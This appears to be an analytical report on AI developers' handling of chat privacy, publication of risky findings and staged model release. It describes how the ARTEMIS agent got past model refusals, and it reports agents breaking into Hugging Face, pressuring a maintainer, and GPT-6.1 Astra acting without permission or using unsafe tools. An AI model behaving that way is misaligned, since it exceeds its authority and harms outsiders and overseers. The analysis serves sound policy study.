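Human review has benefits, since the contractors are partly trying to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The main problem is that users don't expect it, and some had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret. When Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked whether OpenAI had explicitly told users about the reviewers, the company didn't answer directly, and later pointed to a web page that mentions human review as a way to improve performance.

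The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also has people review real chats, but only from users who have the model-improvement setting switched on. A setting gives meaningful consent only if people know what it allows. Companies could put "people may read your chats" beside the switch, in the same size type.

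### Defaults, retention and opting out

Most users never change a default, so the default largely determines whose conversations a company uses. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six large US developers in 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. ChatGPT trains on chats by default for Free, Plus and Pro users but not for business and education customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Organisations with lawyers and bargaining power therefore get more privacy by default than individuals do.

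Defaults can also change after people have come to rely on them. In December 2024 Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic didn't train on users' conversations by default. In August 2025 the company asked its consumer users whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to allow it. For those who allowed it, the company also extended retention from 30 days to five years. Anthropic argued that models take years to develop, which might justify keeping a chat for one or two years but hardly for five.

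Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his divorce in March, with the training setting on. In April, the company copies the chat into a training set without his name. He switches the setting off in May and deletes the chat in June. Tom's Hardware reports that neither step works retroactively on ChatGPT, so the April copy may survive. With his name removed, the company may no longer be able to find his chat in the dataset to delete it. A developer could wait 60 days before copying any conversation and tell users about the deadline, so that they have time to delete messages they regret.

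EPIC's 2026 audit looked at a different choice, whether people can stop companies from selling or sharing their data. It covered 38 companies, including data brokers and dating apps. ETV Bharat reports that EPIC found Google, Meta and OpenAI didn't clearly link to opt-out forms from their home pages or privacy policies, and that Meta and OpenAI made people log in before opting out. EPIC campaigns for stronger privacy law, so it was looking for faults, but anyone can check whether a link exists. EPIC also argues that even perfect forms wouldn't be enough, since people would have to contact every company that holds their data.

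A developer can test its opt-out by asking 50 ordinary users to find it and timing them. The developer should offer separate switches for training, human review and advertising, because someone may be happy for his conversations to improve a model but not want a contractor to read about his divorce.

### Advertising based on chats

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's European privacy policy describes two kinds of ads for users of the Free and Go plans. Personalised ads draw on account details and past chats, and require consent. Generic ads rely on legitimate interest and use the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. The policy also mentions a free version with no ads but more restrictions.

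"Generic" is a misleading word for an ad chosen from what someone has just typed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ads don't use past chats or memories, which fits generic ads but not personalised ones. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели* reports that switching personalisation off doesn't stop ads based on the current conversation. The man asking about his divorce could therefore refuse personalised ads and still see an ad for a lawyer.

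OpenAI promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers to reach particular people, but only if at least 25,000 or so match ChatGPT accounts, which makes it hard to single anyone out. An advertiser could still learn the topic of a person's conversation from a click if, for example, the ad was shown only in conversations about divorce.

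Zoë Hitzig, who co-wrote the ChatGPT usage study, resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing ads. She argues that people built up an "archive of human candor" because they believed the chatbot had no hidden agenda, and she worries that a company dependent on advertising will be tempted to exploit it. She points out that Facebook gradually abandoned its early promises about users' control of their data. She doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself.

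She suggests giving a board of independent experts and users binding authority over which conversations a company may use for advertising. She also proposes putting the data in a trust or cooperative, like the Swiss cooperative MIDATA, whose members decide case by case whether to share their health records with researchers. The board seems more practical for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, few of whom would want to consider each request. The board would need the power to stop a change before it took effect, since users can't take back what they have already told the chatbot.

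## Deciding whether to publish a risky finding

Researchers at a frontier developer sometimes learn something that would help an attacker, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. They then have to decide what to do with the paper, the data and the code, since other people may need the same details to build a defence. Biologists and computer security researchers have faced this choice for decades and have developed quite different habits.

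### The bird flu papers

The two H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011, from Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, described mutations that let the virus spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) asked the journals, Science and Nature, to leave out the methods because it feared bioterrorism and also feared that publication would draw more laboratories to the work, making an accident more likely, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that both journals held the papers back.

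In March 2012, after the authors revised their papers and provided new data, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority thought the mutations, as described, didn't seem to produce a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on flu.

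The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted that health officials could benefit from it soon, because surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The members applied much the same test but disagreed about how much the paper would help an attacker and how soon it would help anyone else.

All of them agreed that researchers needed a way to share sensitive details only with people who had a legitimate use for them, but no such system existed in 2012. The board also noted that researchers should address these risks early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready to print.

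### What US policy covers now

American policy has since moved towards earlier decisions. A March 2012 policy required early review of federally funded research on listed pathogens. A 2024 policy widened that review and extended it to research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Critics doubted that such reviews stopped much research. A federal panel set up under a 2017 policy examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the magazine Reason (2025).

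The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace it within 90 days and stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens harmful new properties. The replacement came out almost a year late, on July 28, 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the new policy can apply to any biological agent, sends borderline projects to an independent body, and can bar violators from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

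The virologist Wain-Hobson writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the new US policy prohibits federal funding for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Some supporters of stricter rules are uneasy about it, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who said it could turn out to be either too lax or too strict (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). About half of the 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

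The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research will rarely determine whether an AI developer can publish a finding. It does not cover purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part, though the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy also works mainly through federal funding, and Congress would have to pass a law before the government could manage the risks of privately funded work. A developer that uses its own money to study a model and finds that it can help design toxins therefore has to decide for itself whether to publish.

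### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

People who find a flaw in software usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the company responsible, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives companies 90 days. If the company finishes the fix in time, the team allows another 30 days for users to install it. The deadline pressures companies that would rather ignore the report.

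Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this works for software. A company can often write a fix within weeks, the fix usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects people only temporarily.

Other fields lack some of computer security's advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Publishing a flaw in computer security usually leads to a cheap repair, but the only complete remedy here was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

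### Whether AI findings resemble software flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication will help defenders less in AI than in software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For instance, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can remove. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

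They were replying to researchers who had published text generators and defended that choice with arguments from computer security. The makers of Grover, which writes fake news articles, argued that malicious people could easily build their own system and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a model that OpenAI was withholding, to show that partial secrecy was futile.

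Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a capable state may not need a risky paper to mount an attack, but many other attackers do. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon, because every team could use it. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for results that nobody has published yet. But Shevlane and Dafoe would also disregard how little a paper adds to existing literature. That seems to go too far, because repeating a method that anyone can already look up does little harm.

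Some AI weaknesses are software flaws, and because a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, a repair can reach every user at once. But a model can be harder to repair than a line of code. The method that Ahmed and colleagues used to extract books still worked on some systems 90 days after they warned the companies.

Defenders of openness are also right that society can't adapt to a danger it hasn't heard of, but researchers can often publish a warning without releasing the tool itself. Once a bank knows that software can copy voices, for example, it can stop accepting them as proof of identity, even if it doesn't have the software.

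### Five questions to ask before publishing

A team can work through the decision in this order.

1. **Who could misuse the result?** The team should name realistic attackers and what else they would need, such as money, equipment or laboratory skill.
2. **What does it add to what is already available?** The comparison should cover the paper, data and code separately. Code helps people with little skill, while a new idea mostly helps experts.
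3. **Does a defence exist, and how long will it take to reach the people at risk?** A repair that half of them never install protects only half.
4. **Who benefits from openness?** Defenders may need the details, other scientists may need to check the result, and the public may need to know that a product is unsafe.
5. **Which form of publication gives those people what they need with the least help to an attacker?**

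The third question largely determines whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering a weakness on their own. If a repair takes three months, there is about a 6% chance that they find it before then, whereas publishing immediately would reveal it to them. If the repair takes five years, the chance rises to about 70%. By then secrecy will probably have failed, and the people at risk will have gone five years without a warning. When a repair would take that long, the team should publish the warning early and withhold only the details.

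| Form | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The result adds little for attackers, or the defence is in place | Nobody can undo it |
| Delayed | A repair is on its way | Attackers may find the weakness first |
| Redacted | People can act on the warning without the method | Others can't check the result |
| Restricted to vetted readers | Defenders need details that would also help attackers | Someone has to run the vetting for years |
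| Withheld | The result is close to a complete recipe and no defence exists | Defenders get no warning |

The best form can change over time, so the team should set a date to reconsider.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences that encode toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that this software no longer recognised it. Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been toxic.

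They took their procedure from computer security and told very few people at first. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom to include. If someone could repeat the experiment within a few hours, there was little point in keeping that person out. The work then went as follows:

- **Late 2023:** The major screening providers had a first repair within a week or two, according to Wittmann. The team then extended its tests from one toxin to 72 proteins.
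- **July 2024:** After about ten months of confidential work, the team told members of an industry consortium about the weakness and where to get the repair.
- **December 2024:** It released a preprint that left out much of the detail.
- **October 2025:** Science published the full study, with the most sensitive material under restricted access.

The repaired software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The 3% it missed are a reason to keep some material restricted even after the repair.

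Deciding what to publish took far longer than the repair. Wittmann said on Microsoft Research's podcast that the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years on the decision. Some of the experts they consulted wanted everything made public so that people could build defences, while others wanted nothing shared. Science rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

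The solution was to have a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), control access to the sensitive material. As Horvitz explains in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) and his colleagues add on the podcast, the system works like this:

1. The team sorted the material into three tiers of rising risk: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code.
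2. A researcher applies to IBBIS with a name, an affiliation and an intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. Anyone it turns down gets the reasons and can respond.
4. Approved researchers sign an agreement on how they will use the material, including a promise not to pass it on.
5. IBBIS can release material publicly once the risk has fallen, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

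Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep this arrangement running indefinitely. Horvitz believes Science is the first leading journal to formally endorse one of this kind. The bird flu board had asked for one 13 years earlier.

The arrangement also made the paper more open. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says the published version contains a lot of information missing from the preprint. The team asked whether making each item public would change the risk at all, and for much of the information it would not. Without restricted tiers, the authors might have left out anything they had doubts about.

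Screening still has gaps. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that it is voluntary and that some companies sell benchtop machines that let a laboratory make DNA without a supplier. But these gaps aren't a strong argument against publishing the study, because an attacker who can avoid screening has no need to disguise a sequence.

This case fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument better than it might seem. The misuse would involve AI, but the weakness was in software that a few organisations could update, so it made sense to wait for a repair. If a study showed how chatbots win the trust of lonely people, there would be no comparable repair to wait for.

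Two years is also too long for most AI findings. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies involved, notes that the design tools in the study are already out of date, and would like the tests repeated every six months. Developers could release findings sooner by arranging a vetting body and agreeing on tiers before they have a finding to release. Most university laboratories couldn't pay for a permanent vetting body, so funders or journals would have to provide a shared one.

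### Releasing an AI hacking tool

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professionals at finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). Their own tool, ARTEMIS, directs several language models at once. Its better version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

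Lin and colleagues handled the university's network well. A review board approved the work, someone watched each AI session and could stop it, and the university fixed every weakness before publication. Their decision to release ARTEMIS as free software is more debatable. They give four reasons for it.

The tool serves defenders as well as attackers, but that doesn't settle whether to publish it. Lin and colleagues argue that small organisations can't afford constant security testing by people, and that a version of ARTEMIS costing about $18 an hour could help them. That version beat only five of the ten professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, roughly what a professional earns. Defenders also have to repair whatever the tool finds, while an attacker may need only one opening.

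The study's own results make it hard to accept the argument that releasing ARTEMIS adds minimal risk because similar tools exist and anyone can easily make one. Two existing tools, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, a third stalled early, and the rest did worse than most of the professionals. ARTEMIS ran on the same models as the two that refused, but met no refusals. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how ARTEMIS organises and instructs the models, which the release makes public. In the argument's favour, ARTEMIS did no better than a simpler tool on a standard set of hacking exercises, and the main comparison involved one network and very few runs. But results too weak to show that ARTEMIS adds risk would also be too weak to show that it is much better than existing tools.

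Regulators need evidence, and the paper provides it. They can read that an AI agent outperformed nine professionals without the agent being available for everyone to download.

**Others must be able to reproduce the work.** Outsiders can inspect the code, but repeating the main experiment requires access to the university's network, which has since been repaired. Vetted researchers could check the code under an arrangement like the one at IBBIS.

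Releasing ARTEMIS may still have been the right decision, since small organisations might fail a vetting process and skilled criminals can write their own tools. But the case for it depends on the benefit to defenders, not on the claim of minimal risk. It would have been safer for Lin and colleagues to first give the tool to security teams and tell the models' developers how it got past refusals, then release it to everyone a few months later. They don't say in their ethics statement whether they gave the developers advance notice.

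### Why conference review comes too late

Many AI researchers don't have to write about misuse until they submit a paper to a conference. NeurIPS began requiring a statement on broader impact in 2020 and moved the subject into its paper checklist a year later. The checklist asks about possible harms and safeguards for releasing risky data or models. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, and the organisers can reject it.

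By then the team has finished the experiments and may have posted the paper online, which NeurIPS allows. A rejection takes away some prestige but leaves the method in circulation. A developer that publishes only on its own website never has to answer the questions. The checklist also includes a question about whether authors have released their data and code, so it encourages both openness and caution. Science's reviewers also encouraged openness when they asked the protein team for details it had withheld.

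Ethics statements can also become routine. Lin and colleagues say their reasons for releasing ARTEMIS echo those in two earlier papers on AI hacking, but an argument that a tool adds little risk has to be made separately for each tool.

The checklist is still worth keeping because it prompts some authors to think about misuse for the first time, but it would do more good at the start of a project. A developer could require written answers to the five questions before approving the work, and update them when results arrive. Conferences could treat a paper with restricted data as reproducible if vetted researchers can get the data, so that careful authors aren't at a disadvantage.

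### Secrecy that protects the company

A developer can also publish too little and justify it by citing safety. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and how the company had trained it, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason mattered. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI and grown more reluctant to publish work that competitors could use or that made its Gemini model look bad.

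Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, had left the company. According to Wired, he had complained of a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI defended the team's work. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to judge because they can't see what the company hasn't published.

Developers can use the first of the five questions to identify many bad reasons for secrecy. For example, a developer might find that heavy use of its chatbot makes people lonelier, or that its model gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English. Users and doctors could use these findings, but hardly any attacker could, so the risk of misuse is no reason to withhold them.

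When a finding really is dangerous, a developer can show good faith by letting vetted outsiders see it, such as a government institute, an independent biosecurity expert or the security team of a rival with the same weakness. The developer has no safety reason to refuse them, because it only needs to keep the finding from attackers. If it refuses all of them, it is probably withholding the finding for some other reason.

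Developers should record each decision to withhold a finding, the reason for it, who made it and when they will review it. Someone outside the product team should be able to challenge the decision. A yearly count of withheld findings, grouped into security, privacy and commercial reasons, would reveal little to attackers. Researchers need a contractual right to take an unwelcome safety result to an outside body if the company won't publish it.

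## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can let a few people use the model, see what goes wrong and then decide whether to let in more. Developers call this staged release. It gives them choices that researchers no longer have once a paper is public.

### Five rungs of access

Few models go through all five of the rungs below, and developers sometimes skip one or open two at once.

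| Rung | What the developer can learn | Who is exposed | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Whether the model keeps to its limits in daily work | Staff, and outsiders if an agent or the weights get out | Nearly everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted testers | Dangerous abilities, and ways around the safeguards | Testers, and anyone their agents can reach | Access, but not what testers have learned |
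| Limited customers | How the model behaves in real work | Customers and the people they serve | Access, but not actions the model has taken |
| Public interface | Rare harms and uses nobody planned | All users and the people they affect | The model, within about a day, but not the harm |
| Open weights | What outsiders find when they modify the model | Everyone | Nothing |

Even the first two stages can put outsiders at risk. During OpenAI's own testing, its agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent run by AISI, which is about as well vetted as any tester, pressured a software maintainer. The model could also be stolen. Anthropic described its Mythos model as "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers", Gizmodo reports, and in early April it began moving about 150 product engineers to work such as security.

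*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides access somewhat differently, into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's site, available to other software through the cloud, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is perhaps better understood as a way of moving between the other levels. Solaiman mainly argues that each level trades one danger for another, since closed systems concentrate power in the developer and open ones are harder to protect from misuse.

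By far the largest step is from a public interface to open weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why developers might not release the weights. Under structured access, people use a model without holding a copy. The developer has to restrict what they can do with the model and prevent them from modifying it to remove the restrictions. Both are much easier when the model runs in the cloud, since anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

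A developer can also reach the last stage of release by accident. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked in 2022 before their planned public release.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI's account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, says OpenAI also wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

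The smallest version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime it worked with outside researchers and looked for misuse, but found very little. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model added little to what people could already download, OpenAI had good reason to release it.

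Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and complained that other researchers couldn't check its claims. Two Brown University students rebuilt the full model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published their copy in August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

The lack of misuse was also weaker evidence than it looked. Until August, anyone planning a propaganda campaign had only the two smallest versions, and might have been waiting for something better. OpenAI hadn't said in advance how much misuse would stop the next release, so it had to judge the evidence as it came in.

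GPT-2 differed from most later staged releases because anyone could download each version as soon as it came out. OpenAI could withhold later versions, but it couldn't withdraw a version once it was published. Developers now usually give more people access to the same model over time, so they can still withdraw it if something goes wrong.

### What a period without harm can prove

If *n* people try a new model and none is harmed, the true rate of harm, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/n, so a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. The table applies this result to a chatbot with 1.2 billion users.

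| People who tried it, none harmed | Highest plausible rate | Users harmed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,600 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 36 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be far lower. But even a test with 10,000 people, which is a large group, can't rule out serious harm to several hundred thousand users. To get the reassurance in the last row, a developer would first have to give the model to 100 million people, which is nearly the same as releasing it.

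The calculation also makes three assumptions, each of which can be badly wrong: that the testers are like the later users, that the developer notices every harm, and that the rate stays the same.

**Attackers** are rare among testers and change their methods. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use the model for a serious crime. A random group of 10,000 testers would have about a 90% chance of including no attackers, and a vetted group would be even less likely to include one. A population of 1.2 billion users would include 12,000. They would also learn from one another, so a method that one attacker finds in the second month could be common among them by the third.

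Some harms develop too slowly for a short test. If a chatbot gradually makes people dependent on it over a year, a month of testing will show almost nothing. The developer may also hear about only a few cases of quicker harms. If it learns of one case in ten, 10,000 testers give it no more information than 1,000 would, and the upper limit rises from 360,000 people to 3.6 million.

Thirty-six cases of bad tax advice would hardly matter, but a single catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, could kill millions. To be 95% confident that fewer than one such event would occur among 1.2 billion users, a developer would need to see none among 3.6 billion testers, three times as many people as will ever use the product. Staged release can't provide that evidence, so a developer has to test directly whether the model could help cause such an event and whether the safeguards would prevent it.

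### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Most frontier developers have a written safety framework that lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

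These definitions describe what testers should look for but leave a lot to judgment, including how many systems count as "many". The rule for release is even vaguer, because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An outside expert could read the framework and the test results and still not know whether the company should release the model.

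Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if it couldn't provide the safeguards a model required. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, explains that the company now treats some demanding measures, including a high standard of protection against theft, as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. It will also match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. GovAI's researchers stress that Anthropic isn't lowering any safeguard it already has, but their initial reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

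Anthropic's reason, as PC Gamer quotes it, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This argument has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone loses its influence over the technology, and its users may move to a worse product. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. On that reading, the least careful competitor effectively sets the standard, and a promise to pause no longer holds during a race, when it would be most useful.

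Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it has since delayed some of its work, but the public can no longer say in advance that it must pause.

### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, without releasing it to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company restricted the model to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners would use it to find and fix such flaws before other developers' models could find them.

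The restriction on models of this class lasted nine weeks. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. It gave the existing partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nine weeks is less than the 90 days Project Zero usually allows for fixing a single flaw, and the partners had thousands to deal with. Many of the flaws were probably still there, so the decision to release the model publicly depended heavily on the safeguards.

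OpenAI took longer to prepare GPT-6 Astra for release after early evidence that the model might warrant a Critical rating for cybersecurity. The company paused some training for two weeks, held back larger runs for longer and strengthened its safeguards. On September 1 it confirmed the rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

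OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra according to the kind of work. A small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by customers of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Everyone else would get a version that refuses requests to use those abilities. Astra opened on September 3 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers due to follow "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). OpenAI could find out within a few days whether the service crashes, but it would need longer to find out whether people are misusing it.

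The evidence for Astra's safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with a cyberattack, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an average refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model resists someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The real chance should be lower, because attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts.

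OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because the model never attacked the surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Later that month, AISI published results from supply-chain simulations in which Astra did worse than its predecessors. The tests differed, so both results can be true, but customers would have benefited from seeing AISI's results before the release.

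OpenAI had planned to release **GPT-6.1 Astra** in October but announced in late September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. These changes may be related, since a model that pushes through obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

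The decision shows that internal testing can stop a planned release for reasons other than dangerous knowledge. Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Setting a higher bar for release than for internal use is questionable when a model exceeds its authority, because it may harm strangers who never use it.

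OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). It opened the model to several paid plans and outside developers the same day, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Earlier that month, it had been more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rates Critical. Selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised attacks on clients' systems, got access first, and the programme's other approved customers were due to get it over the following weeks (NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*).

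On November 30 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)).

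*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. It adds that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, and that the hold on some newer models lasts until the filters against misuse improve. Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress. The delay is probably real, though, because the company had mentioned one in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

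### How these releases compare with drug trials

A new drug also reaches people in stages. Phase 1 typically tests its safety and dose on 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tries it on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to several thousand. After a regulator approves the drug, doctors and the manufacturer report side effects that were too rare for the trials to detect.

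Many large clinical trials have an independent data monitoring committee, which can see each group's results while the company and the doctors can't, and can recommend stopping the trial. It works from rules that the investigators set before the trial, partly because checking the data repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If investigators check a useless drug five times and claim success the first time a result passes the usual 5% threshold, they will be wrong about 14% of the time. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until some version passes a noisy safety test has the same problem.

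| Feature | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that grow in steps | No, each version went to everyone | Yes | Yes, but only days apart for ordinary use |
| Criteria fixed in advance | No | Only in general terms | For capability, less so for safeguards |
| Outside body that can stop the release | No | No | No |
| Access the developer can withdraw | No | Yes | Yes |

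GPT-6.1 Astra resembles a drug that fails an early trial, except that the company ran the trial, set the bar and judged the result.

The time between stages matters as much as the number of stages. In 2006 doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers a new antibody, TGN1412, only minutes apart, and all six became critically ill. If the doctors had waited to see how the first man reacted, they would probably have spared the other five. Anthropic has introduced a similar wait of 14 days between training a new frontier model and using it internally for research into more capable ones. Tech Trenches objects that safety work is exempt and that the company decides what counts as safety work.

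Developers could easily write stopping rules. Suppose a developer will accept one serious harm per 100,000 customers and plans to release a model to 100,000 customers for 60 days. It could promise to stop if it confirms four cases. At the acceptable rate, the chance of four or more cases is only about 2%, so the rule would rarely stop a model that meets the developer's standard. At ten times that rate, the chance is about 99%. The rule would work only for harms that the developer can detect within 60 days, but it would be public before anyone had a reason to weaken it.

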